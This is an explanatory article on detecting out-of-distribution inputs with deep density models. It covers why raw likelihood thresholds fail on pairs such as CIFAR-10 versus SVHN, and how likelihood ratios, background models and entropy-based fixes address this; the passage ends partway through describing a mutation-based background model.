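# Likelihood ratios and summary statistics for detecting out-of-distribution inputs with density models

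## Flagging unfamiliar inputs by their likelihood, and how that fails

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning system's training data. Inputs from the same source are called in-distribution. One long-standing approach fits a probability model to the training data and flags any input to which the model assigns a low probability. This approach needs no labels and no examples of OOD inputs, which nobody can list in advance. But with modern neural networks it fails on some of the simplest test cases, and much research since 2018 has tried to fix it.

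Classifiers need such an alarm because they have to pick one of their labels whatever the input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs, which may confidently label an airplane a cat or a dog if the airplane shares the features that separate the two animals. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, asks for models that can signal "I don't know", and notes that most models in practical use cannot.

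Identifying bacteria from DNA in a patient's blood could speed up the diagnosis of sepsis, but 60 to 80 percent of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has yet identified, according to estimates cited in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019). A classifier trained on the known classes would often receive sequences from unknown bacteria and assign them to known classes. If a detector screens the inputs first, the system can abstain or pass the case to a human expert. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) describes this use for high-risk fields such as healthcare.

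### Bishop's rule and the models behind it

One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to fit a density model $p_\theta(x)$ to the training data and flag any input $x$ with $p_\theta(x) < \tau$, where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. This is equivalent to flagging inputs with a high score $S(x) = -\log p_\theta(x)$. Choosing $\tau$ requires only in-distribution data. An operator who accepts 5 percent false alarms sets $\tau$ so that 5 percent of held-out familiar inputs have densities below it. The rule goes back to Bishop (1994). *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* identified novel inputs as an important source of error in networks in routine use and tested a measure of novelty on a system that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

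There are two arguments for the rule. First, the training set had few examples where the density is low, so a classifier trained on the same data had little to learn from there. Second, a density must integrate to one, so training that raises it on familiar data must lower it somewhere else. The second argument is correct, but it doesn't show where the density falls.

A small color photograph consists of thousands of numbers, and no textbook distribution describes it well. Researchers use neural networks from four families.

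Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN and its successor PixelCNN++, predict each value from those before it. The log-likelihood of the whole input is then a sum over its $D$ values:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \log p_\theta(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})$$

Normalizing flows use an invertible function $f$ to turn an image into a code $z = f(x)$ of the same size, and they assume that the codes follow a simple distribution $p_Z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula gives the exact density of the image:

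$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

The first term measures how likely the code is. The second term, called the volume term, accounts for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. Most of the early experiments used a flow called Glow.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also has a code, usually much smaller than the image, and a decoder that turns each code into a distribution over images. Computing the exact likelihood would require averaging over every possible code, so VAEs typically provide only a lower bound on it (Kim and Yoon, 2026, *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*).

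Diffusion models learn to reverse a process that gradually turns data into noise. Flow-matching models learn a velocity field, which defines a differential equation that turns noise into data, and a diffusion model can also be expressed this way. To compute an image's log-likelihood, one runs the equation backwards from the image to a noise vector, takes the log-density of that vector, and adds a term for how much space expands or contracts along the path. Normalizing flows use the same calculation, but with separate layers instead of a continuous path.

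### Units and a yardstick

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability or density that a model assigns to an input. Since it grows with the size of the input, papers often convert it to bits per dimension:

$$\text{BPD}(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p_\theta(x)}{D}$$

For a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, $D$ is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Raw storage takes 8 bits per value, and a good model needs between 3 and 4 on photographs. Low bits per dimension mean high likelihood, so Bishop's rule flags images with high bits per dimension.

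To grade a detector without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the share of OOD inputs it catches against the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold, and measure the area under that curve (AUROC). The area equals the chance that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three familiar images score 3.1, 3.5 and 3.9 bits per dimension and two OOD images score 3.3 and 4.2, where a higher score is more suspicious. The image at 4.2 scores higher than all three familiar images and the one at 3.3 scores higher than only one, so four of the six pairs are ranked correctly and the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. If the 4.2 were 2.4 instead, only one pair would be ranked correctly and the AUROC would drop to 0.17. Guessing gives 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.17 means the score separates the two groups fairly well, but in the wrong order.

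### The 2018 experiments

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the rule's central assumption in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and another on Fashion-MNIST (grayscale pictures of clothing). They then computed each model's likelihoods for held-out images from its own dataset and for images of the same size from a second dataset. The second dataset was SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs) for the CIFAR-10 model and MNIST (handwritten digits) for the Fashion-MNIST model.

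Both models gave the unfamiliar images higher likelihoods, meaning fewer bits per dimension. Under the CIFAR-10 model, CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Under the Fashion-MNIST model, test images of clothing averaged 2.958 and MNIST digits 1.833. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the average gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 comes to about 3,300 bits, a factor of roughly $10^{994}$ in density. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods lay to the right of the CIFAR-10 one, so the gap was not due to a few odd images.

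A third Glow model, trained on SVHN, needed 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN test images. The CIFAR-10 model needed about a third of a bit more per dimension for the same images, but they take so few bits under either model that the difference doesn't show in the raw score.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with a PixelCNN and a VAE, and with Glow models trained on CelebA (celebrity faces) and on ImageNet (a large, varied photo collection). *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN case. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the result nearly unchanged, and stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN scored higher at every stage. A Glow variant whose volume term is the same for every input also failed, even though the volume term had favored SVHN while the Gaussian term slightly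 favored CIFAR-10.

Ren and colleagues report AUROCs for PixelCNN++, averaged over ten runs. The average was 0.089 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested against MNIST, and 0.095 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN. The second figure means that the models assigned a random SVHN house number a lower likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 photograph in fewer than one pair out of ten. A separate PixelCNN in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) scored 0.074 and 0.113 on the same two tests.

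### A failure with a direction

Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would fail when the training and test datasets are swapped, because Bishop's rule works almost perfectly there. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) measured an AUROC of 0.987 for a flow trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, and 1.000 for one trained on MNIST and tested against Fashion-MNIST.

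Even for a single model, neither flagging low likelihoods nor flagging high ones works for every kind of unfamiliar input. Bomatter and colleagues took a flow-matching model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images. Flagging low likelihoods gave an AUROC of 1.00 for added Gaussian noise, but only 0.19 for altered contrast and 0.20 for zoom blur. Flagging high likelihoods instead would catch most of the blurred images but miss the noisy ones.

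The good results on the reverse pairs are also somewhat suspect. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) trained Glow and diffusion models on each of four image sets and ranked all four by likelihood under each model, using the likelihood of a single denoising step for the diffusion models. The choice of training set had surprisingly little influence on the ranking. If SVHN ranks near the top whatever the training set, then a model trained on SVHN will correctly flag CIFAR-10, but mostly because of properties of SVHN images and only in small part because CIFAR-10 is unfamiliar. The properties usually suspected are low-level features, above all the simplicity of the images.

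For the Glow variant with a constant volume term, Nalisnick and colleagues could derive the direction. They expanded the log-likelihood to second order around a point $x_0$, the mean that the two data sets roughly share. With $p^*$ for the training distribution, $q$ for the other one and $\Sigma$ for their covariance matrices, the difference in average log-likelihood becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p_\theta(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\left\{ \nabla^2_{x_0} \log p_\theta(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*}) \right\}$$

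With Gaussian codes the curvature term is negative, so the data set with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood. SVHN's pixels vary less than CIFAR-10's in all three color channels, so the formula predicts that likelihood will fail to flag SVHN images under a model trained on CIFAR-10 but will flag CIFAR-10 images under a model trained on SVHN. It also implies that graying a photograph, which shrinks its variance, should raise its likelihood, and it did. Nalisnick and colleagues call the expansion crude, and the derivation covers only one restricted kind of flow, so it cannot fully explain how PixelCNNs or VAEs behave.

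A model that assigns such high likelihoods to house numbers still never generates them. Kamkari and colleagues stress that these models generate images resembling their training data, and that a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST gives its own samples notably lower likelihoods than it gives MNIST digits. This can happen because the likelihood is a density, not a probability, and the chance of drawing a sample from a region is the density times the region's volume. For example, a spike with a density of 1,000 over an interval one millionth wide holds only a thousandth of the total probability. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, volumes can be far smaller than that.

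Constant images are an extreme case, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 Glow model. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) used a sampler that targets high-density regions of diffusion models. It produced cartoon-like drawings and blurry images, although the training sets contained no such images and ordinary samplers do not produce them.

The problem persists in newer models. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) found higher likelihoods for SVHN than for CIFAR-10 with a diffusion model. The table gives AUROC values for the plain likelihood score, with the training set named first in each pair.

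| Model | Source | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | MNIST / Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | Ren and colleagues, 2019 | 0.095 | – | 0.089 | – |
| Normalizing flow | Kamkari and colleagues, 2024 | 0.063 | 0.987 | 0.073 | 1.000 |
| Diffusion model | Kamkari and colleagues, 2024 | 0.064 | 0.996 | 0.240 | 0.996 |
| Residual flow | Kim and Yoon, 2026 | 0.026 | 0.997 | 0.880 | 0.979 |
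| Flow matching | Bomatter and colleagues, 2026 | 0.105 | 0.980 | – | – |

The likelihood fails on the color pair in every case, and by about as much in 2026 as in 2019. Results on the grayscale pair vary more. In Kim and Yoon's set-up, which enlarges the images to 32 by 32 pixels and copies the gray channel three times, the likelihood detects MNIST quite well. Results on other pairs fall in between. For example, with CIFAR-10 as the training set and CelebA as the OOD data, Bomatter and colleagues measured 0.496, about the same as guessing.

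Two kinds of fix keep the density model but change how the detector uses it. One divides the likelihood by that of a background model, a second model meant to capture what familiar and unfamiliar inputs have in common, so that an image doesn't score higher just because any model would give it a high likelihood. The other computes several statistics of an input, which may include the likelihood, and checks whether their values are typical of the training data, so the detector can flag an input whose likelihood is too high as well as one whose likelihood is too low.

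## What changes when one density is divided by another

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the problem of choosing between two fully specified sources for an observation. Let familiar inputs have density $p$ and unfamiliar inputs density $q$, and suppose the operator of a detector tolerates false alarms on at most a share $\alpha$ of the familiar inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test within that limit catches more unfamiliar inputs than the one that flags $x$ whenever

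$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} > \lambda$$

with $\lambda$ chosen to use up the allowance $\alpha$ exactly.

Flagging a small region of input space adds the region's probability under $p$ to the false-alarm rate and its probability under $q$ to the detection rate. The ratio $q/p$ is therefore the gain in detection rate per unit of false-alarm rate. The best detector flags regions in decreasing order of this ratio until the false-alarm rate reaches $\alpha$. Swapping a flagged region for an unflagged one with the same probability under $p$ would not raise the detection rate, because the unflagged region's ratio is no higher.

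The ratio wins at every false-alarm rate, so it also has the highest possible AUROC, as Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, point out. They add a Bayesian version. If a share $\pi$ of all incoming inputs is unfamiliar, the probability that a given $x$ is one of them is

$$\Pr(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}$$

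The probability that an input is unfamiliar rises with $q/p$ whatever the value of $\pi$, so ranking inputs by this ratio also ranks them by that probability. Most OOD papers use $p/q$ instead and flag low values, which gives the same ranking.

The density $p$ alone can rank inputs very differently from the ratio. Lin and Gu (2023), in *FLatS*, take familiar data from a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar data from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance 0.01. The familiar density is highest at 0, so Bishop's rule would flag that point last, but the unfamiliar density there is ten times as high. At 1, where the familiar density is lower, the unfamiliar density is only about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ times the familiar one. A detector that compared the two densities would therefore flag 0 and pass 1.

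Zhang and Wischik argue from such examples that the 2018 results were never a paradox, because narrow data lying inside broad data will score higher than the broad data even under a perfectly learned density. They distinguish two tasks that Bishop's rule treats as one. The first is detecting outliers, meaning unusual draws from the familiar source, and low density is a reasonable sign of these. The second is deciding whether a point came from some other source, which requires comparing the point's density under the familiar source with a second density.

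In practice, $q$ is unknown. The lemma covers only one fully specified alternative. Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026) explain in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, a review of searches for new particles, that for a family of alternatives there is generally no single test that is best against every member. For example, if the familiar data form a round Gaussian cloud, the best test against a narrower cloud flags points near the center, while the best test against a wider cloud flags points far from it, so no single test is best against both.

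In practice, then, a background model $b$ stands in for $q$. Zhang and Wischik argue that this makes the likelihood ratio a principled method rather than a hack for repairing the likelihood. Lin and Gu are more critical of the early ratio methods, whose backgrounds were not models of unfamiliar data. The lemma supports their criticism, because its guarantee is for the ratio of the two true densities. A ratio with a different denominator has that guarantee only to the extent that it ranks inputs in the same order.

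### The background hidden in a plain threshold

Dividing every density by the same constant doesn't change their order, so Bishop's rule is already a likelihood ratio with a uniform distribution as the background. Bishop presented it that way in 1994, explaining that if novel inputs are spread evenly over a region, the optimal decision there is to threshold $p$.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) extend the result to the AUROC in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their proof starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that a score is optimal if it ranks inputs as $q/p$ does. A score computed from $p(x)$ alone can do this only if $q/p$ is a function of $p$, which means that inputs with the same familiar density $p$ must also have the same unfamiliar density $q$. A constant $q$ meets this condition. The ratio is then proportional to $1/p$,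 so no detector can do better than one that flags low densities.

A uniform $q$ is sufficient for the plain likelihood to be optimal, but not necessary. Suppose the familiar data form a round Gaussian cloud and the unfamiliar data form a wider one with the same center. As distance from the center increases, $p$ falls and $q/p$ rises, so ranking inputs by low $p$ gives the same order as ranking them by high $q/p$. The plain likelihood is therefore optimal here, although $q$ is far from uniform.

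Uniformity is an odd assumption about photographs, because an image drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values is colored static. The likelihood is the right tool for detecting static, which is consistent with the perfect score that Bomatter and colleagues measured on images with added Gaussian noise. The theorem does not apply to images of house numbers, which look nothing like static.

Järve and colleagues conjecture that one can always transform the input space until the OOD data become uniform, and they leave the proof to future work. Such a transformation exists for a single known $q$ with a positive density on a convex region. Finding it requires knowing $q$, so the conjecture does not remove the need to know $q$. Still, a change of coordinates can turn a bad assumption into a good one, which is itself a difficulty for density scores.

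### The same data in other coordinates

Suppose a quantity $y$ has density proportional to $e^{-ky}$, as many waiting times do, so its density is highest at zero. Its square root $z = \sqrt{y}$ carries the same information, but the density of $z$ is proportional to $z e^{-kz^2}$, which vanishes at zero. An observation at zero is therefore the most normal one if we use the density of $y$ and the most anomalous if we use the density of $z$. Amram and colleagues use this example to warn physicists that "low density" has no meaning without a choice of coordinates.

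Under the change-of-variables formula behind normalizing flows, an invertible map lowers the density where it stretches space and raises it where it squeezes space. A linear map, such as subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, stretches space by the same factor everywhere, so it preserves the order of the densities. A non-linear map can stretch space by different factors in different places, so it can change that order almost arbitrarily.

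In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) start from the principle that, given unlimited data and model capacity, a method's result for an object should not depend on which of two equivalent encodings describes it. Classification meets this standard, since a perfect classifier for one encoding converts directly into a perfect classifier for the other. Density scores do not, as the paper shows with three increasingly strong constructions.

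- Any strictly positive density on a convex region has an invertible map that turns it into a uniform density on a cube. There every input has density 1, and no threshold can tell one from another.
- One can choose the density of every point in advance. Let $s(x)$ be any continuous function that stays above some positive number. Keep all coordinates but the last, and replace the last by $\int_0^{x_D} p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)/s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)\,dt$. The map stretches space by $p/s$, so the new density at each point is exactly $s(x)$. Choosing a small $s$ on the normal inputs makes them look like the anomalies.
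- Fixing the shape of the distribution doesn't help. In two or more dimensions, for any two points there is a continuous invertible map that leaves the overall distribution as it was and exchanges the densities of the two points. A flow that sends all data to a perfect standard Gaussian could thus still rank a given pair either way.

All three hold for the true density, so better training cannot remove the problem.

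In a ratio it disappears. If $y = f(x)$ for an invertible map $f$, the map divides both densities by the same stretching factor, which cancels:

$$\frac{p_Y(y)}{b_Y(y)} = \frac{p_X(x)\,\left|\det \partial f/\partial x\right|^{-1}}{b_X(x)\,\left|\det \partial f/\partial x\right|^{-1}} = \frac{p_X(x)}{b_X(x)}$$

Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, tested this on two-dimensional toy data. They drew background points from a Gaussian centered at 0 in each coordinate and signal points from one centered at 1. They trained a normalizing flow and an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, with the reconstruction error as the score) on background points only. They also trained a classifier to separate pure background from a mixture with 10 percent signal, which gives an output that approximates a density ratio.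 All three detectors worked in the original coordinates. The flow and the autoencoder failed when the coordinates were transformed to make the background uniform, and they systematically rejected the signal under a second transformation, $\tanh(x+2)$. The classifier performed the same in all three coordinate systems.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifier was trained on signal points, which an OOD detector normally doesn't have. The maps were also chosen to worsen detection. On simulated particle collisions with realistic variables, Kasieczka and colleagues found a smaller effect but still judged it too large to ignore.

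The map that makes $b$ uniform has stretching factor $b(x)$ at $x$, so the familiar density in the new coordinates is $p(x)/b(x)$. Dividing by a background is therefore the same as applying Bishop's rule in coordinates where the background is flat. Anyone who thresholds a plain density also chooses a background implicitly, one that is flat in the data's original coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh prefer the ratio because it makes this choice visible, but they stress that the background is still "an explicit guess on how the anomalies should be distributed".

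One fair objection is that nobody feeds detectors maliciously warped images. Le Lan and Dinh answer that cameras, color processing and downsampling all warp the data in ways their designers chose for other purposes. That is true, but it doesn't show that pixel values are a bad choice. A more serious limitation is that the argument concerns densities over continuous values, while digital images consist of whole numbers from 0 to 255. A model such as PixelCNN++ gives each possible image a probability, and relabeling the images doesn't change those probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh concede that their construction does not carry over directly to this case, where the choice of categories is arbitrary instead. Yet PixelCNN++ ranks house numbers above photographs as badly as the flows do, so the choice of coordinates cannot be the whole explanation.

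Coordinates still clearly matter in practice. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the internal features of an image classifier instead of on pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.933 against SVHN. Kamkari and colleagues had measured 0.064 for a diffusion model on pixels. The features discard information and depend heavily on the class labels, so using them is more than a change of coordinates. The method also failed on ImageNet-200, a 200-class photo collection, where its AUROC against near-OOD data was 0.522, compared with 0.709 for a simple Gaussian fitted to the same features. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes.

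### The entropy term

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer an explanation that applies to probabilities and densities alike. Let $P$ be the distribution of the familiar data, $Q$ that of some unfamiliar data, and $M$ the model, with density $m$. Adding and subtracting $\log q$ splits the average log-likelihood of the unfamiliar data in two:

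$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log m(x)] = \mathbb{E}_Q[\log q(x)] - \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{m(x)}\right] = -H(Q) - \mathrm{KL}(Q, M)$$

$H(Q)$ is the entropy of the unfamiliar data, the average negative log-likelihood they would have under their own true distribution. $\mathrm{KL}(Q,M)$ is the KL divergence, the average log-likelihood lost by describing them with $M$ instead. It is never negative, and it is zero only if $M$ and $Q$ are the same. The familiar data split in the same way, and the gap between the two averages is

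$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log m(x)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log m(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(Q,M) - \mathrm{KL}(P,M) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

Bishop's rule requires this gap to be positive. Together, the two KL terms should increase it, because a good model has a small $\mathrm{KL}(P,M)$ and unfamiliar data should have a large $\mathrm{KL}(Q,M)$. The entropies don't depend on the model, so if $H(P)$ exceeds $H(Q)$ by enough, the gap is negative even when $M$ equals $P$ exactly.

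Training does not reveal this, because $H(P)$ does not depend on the model. Photographs of animals and vehicles are more varied than cropped house numbers, and clothing is more varied than digits, so the entropies plausibly differ in the direction needed. Constant images are the extreme case, with almost no entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropies, which are very hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. They also note that the split assumes overlapping distributions. If no image could come from both sources, a perfect model would have an infinite $\mathrm{KL}(Q,M)$, and researchers disagree about whether that is the realistic case.

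Now let $B$ be a background model with density $b$. The average of $\log b$ over the unfamiliar data is $-H(Q) - \mathrm{KL}(Q,B)$. Subtracting it from the average of $\log m$ removes the entropy:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\log \frac{m(x)}{b(x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(Q,B) - \mathrm{KL}(Q,M)$$

The same happens for $P$. The entropy of a continuous distribution can change under an invertible map, but KL divergences cannot, so cancelling the entropy removes the dependence on coordinates.

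What remains is a condition on four divergences. The ratio ranks familiar data above unfamiliar data on average exactly when

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,M) - \mathrm{KL}(Q,B) > \mathrm{KL}(P,M) - \mathrm{KL}(P,B)$$

In words, switching from the background to the in-distribution model must improve the fit to the familiar data more than the fit to the unfamiliar data. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem obtain this result by assuming that $M$ is a good model of $P$ and that $B$ fits the unfamiliar data about as well as the familiar data, or better. The assumption about $B$ is demanding because it concerns data that nobody has seen when choosing the background, and the cancellation of the entropies does not make it hold.

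### A Gaussian example in 3,072 dimensions

A case simple enough to compute by hand has both outcomes. Let the familiar data be standard Gaussian noise with 3,072 values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, and let the model be perfect, so that $M = P = N(0, I)$. Consider two kinds of unfamiliar data with the same mean, a narrow one with variance 0.25 per value and a wide one with variance 4. If the background is Gaussian with variance $v$, data of variance $t$ have an average log-ratio of

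$$\frac{3072}{2}\left[\log v - t\left(1 - \frac{1}{v}\right)\right]$$

The table gives the averages in nats, the unit that natural logarithms produce (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A detector flags low values, so it works if the middle row has the highest number in its column.

| Data | Plain log-likelihood | Ratio, background variance 4 | Ratio, background variance 0.5 | Ratio, equal mixture of both |
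|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow (variance 0.25) | −3,207 | 1,841 | −681 | −680 |
| Familiar (variance 1) | −4,359 | 977 | 471 | 472 |
| Wide (variance 4) | −8,967 | −2,479 | 5,079 | −2,478 |

The plain likelihood identifies the wide data as out-of-distribution but misses the narrow data, which score 1,152 nats higher than the familiar data. In the decomposition, the narrow data lose 977 nats because the model fits them poorly, but gain 2,129 nats because their entropy is lower.

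Log-likelihoods for familiar and unfamiliar data could in principle overlap heavily even if their averages differ. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem rule this out with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. If the average log-likelihood is higher by $\mu$ for unfamiliar data, and $\sigma^2$ is the sum of the variances of the two log-likelihoods, a random unfamiliar input has a higher log-likelihood than a random familiar one with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. Here $\sigma^2$ is 1,632 and $\mu$ is 1,152, so the ranking is wrong for at least 99.8 percent of pairs.

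Dividing by the background density, which has variance 4, shrinks the narrow data's lead from 1,152 nats to 864. The log-ratio still falls steadily with distance from the center, as the log-likelihood does, so every pair of inputs keeps its order and the detector is no better, even though the entropies cancel. The wide background fits the narrow data even worse than the familiar model does. Replacing the background with the familiar model therefore improves the fit most for this data, which keeps it in the lead.

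With the background of variance 0.5, the log-ratio rises with distance. This detector flags the narrow data but gives the wide data by far the highest score, so it misses the wide data, which the plain likelihood detected. Ratios computed on real data can fail in the same way. In Kim and Yoon's tests, one background model lowered the AUROC for MNIST against Fashion-MNIST from 0.979 to 0.087.

An equal mixture of the two backgrounds detects both kinds of data. At each point the mixture is about half as high as the better-fitting of its two parts, so the log-ratio is close to the smaller of the two single log-ratios, plus $\log 2$. It is low both near the center and far away, but it peaks at a distance typical of variance 1.19, a little outside the familiar data. Data with any variance between 1 and about 1.44 therefore score higher on average than the familiar data. At variance 1.2 the average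 is about 730, against 472 for the familiar data. In so many dimensions, distance from the center alone easily separates these data from the familiar data, but the mixture misses them because neither of its parts was designed for them.

### Raising the entropy instead of dividing

The decomposition also suggests a fix that doesn't need a second density model. If unfamiliar inputs score too high because their entropy is too low, adding noise could help by raising it. Kim and Yoon first tested this using their knowledge of which images were unfamiliar. They added Gaussian noise only to the SVHN images and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA. The AUROC climbed quickly toward 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or two to three of the 256 brightness levels.

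They also prove a lower bound. For unfamiliar data in $d$ dimensions with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the gap in average log-likelihood in favor of the familiar data is at least

$$\frac{d}{2}\log\left(e^{2H(Q)/d} + 2\pi e\,\sigma^2\right) - H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P,M)$$

This bound grows with $\sigma^2$. For the narrow Gaussian data above, it turns positive once the noise variance passes 0.75. At that point the noisy data become wider than the familiar data, and the true gap also changes sign. The bound can be loose because it drops the KL divergence between the noisy data and the model, which Kim and Yoon cannot control.

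A working detector doesn't know which inputs to disturb. Their method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), decides by resemblance to the training data:

1. A ResNet-152, an image classifier trained beforehand on ImageNet, turns every training image into a feature vector, and a memory bank stores the vectors.
2. For a test image, the method finds the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between its feature vector and any vector in the bank.
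3. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $0.4\,(1-\lambda)$ to each pixel value, so that an image unlike anything in the bank gets the most noise.
4. The flow computes the log-likelihood of the noisy image, and the detector flags low values.

This raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the OOD data. Across ten pairs of data sets, the lowest AUROC was 0.921, and it stayed above 0.999 for the pairs on which the likelihood already worked.

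The density model may contribute little to this. When Kim and Yoon gave the flow only the noise, without the test image, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 and SVHN was 0.994. Using the similarity $\lambda$ alone as the score, without the flow, gave 0.995 and did at least as well as the full method on nine of the ten pairs. They interpret the noise-only result as evidence that entropy determines the likelihood ordering far more than image content does, which seems right for flows. But as a detector on these benchmarks, SPEM mostly converts a similarity score into noise and then recovers the noise level from the likelihood.

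Kim and Yoon do not claim to beat similarity on the standard pairs, but they separately tested a deliberately poor $\lambda$, drawn at random from two overlapping distributions. This $\lambda$ alone reached an AUROC of about 0.76, and the full method reached between 0.78 and 0.82. However, the familiar data were SVHN, and on the same three pairs the plain likelihood of the same type of flow scores 0.995 or more. The flow improved on a weak similarity signal, but adding noise according to that signal left the full method far below the plain likelihood.

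The method also depends on the ResNet being sensitive to the change. With MNIST digits as the in-distribution data and altered digits as the OOD data, SPEM detected fog, blur and added noise almost perfectly, with AUROCs above 0.99. Its AUROC was only 0.618 for rotated digits and between 0.70 and 0.77 for sheared, shifted and rescaled ones. Moving or turning a digit barely changes its entropy, and the similarity score's AUROC was no higher than 0.79 for any of these four alterations.

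## Background models trained on corrupted data

The best-known background model was developed to detect DNA from unknown bacteria. Ren and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one letter at a time and predicts the next, on DNA fragments from ten known groups. Its likelihoods barely separated those groups from new ones, with an AUROC of 0.626. The likelihoods depended heavily on GC-content, the share of a fragment's letters that are G or C. Bacterial GC-content ranges from 16.5 to 75 percent, and related bacteria tend to have similar values. A fragment from an unknown bacterium could therefore get a high likelihood because of its GC-content, even if it contained no pattern specific to the known groups.

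Black pixels have a similar effect on Fashion-MNIST. The log-likelihoods from a PixelCNN++ trained on this dataset had a correlation of 0.85 with the proportion of black pixels in the image. The model assigned the highest likelihoods mostly to sandals in Fashion-MNIST and 1s in MNIST, which are thin shapes on a large black background. Ren and colleagues mapped the log-likelihood of each pixel and found that the black background dominated the total.

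### Background and semantic parts

Ren and colleagues model an input as a mixture of two kinds of positions. Background positions follow statistics common to a whole population, such as GC-content, while semantic positions carry patterns specific to the familiar data. In a genome the semantic part consists of motifs, which are short recurring sequences, and in a photograph it is the object. If the two parts arise independently, the likelihood factors:

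$$p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$$

A detector should use only the second factor, but nobody knows which positions belong to which part. Dividing by a background model $p_{\theta_0}$ makes it unnecessary to find out:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} = \log\frac{p_\theta(x_B)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_B)} + \log\frac{p_\theta(x_S)}{p_{\theta_0}(x_S)}$$

If both models describe the background equally well, the first term is zero. The second term should be positive for familiar inputs, because the in-distribution model has learned their patterns and the background model has not.

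For an autoregressive model the ratio is a sum over positions, and if the background terms cancel, only the semantic positions remain:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) \approx \sum_{d:\,x_d \in x_S} \log \frac{p_\theta(x_d \mid x_1,\dots,x_{d-1})}{p_{\theta_0}(x_d \mid x_1,\dots,x_{d-1})}$$

The two parts are clearly not independent in photographs, since ships usually have water around them. This matters less than it seems for autoregressive models, because each term in their log-likelihood sum can depend on everything before it.

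The assumption that the two models are equally good on the background matters far more. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) lists it as a drawback of the method, an extra condition that users have to meet for every kind of training data. Ren and colleagues train the background model on corrupted data, so the remaining assumption is that the corruption destroys the semantic patterns and leaves the background statistics unchanged.

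### Mutating the training set

The procedure imitates genetic mutation:

1. Train the in-distribution model on the original data.
2. Make a corrupted copy of the data. Select each position independently with probability $\mu$, the mutation rate, and replace its value with a random one: one of the four letters for DNA, one of the 256 brightness levels for images.
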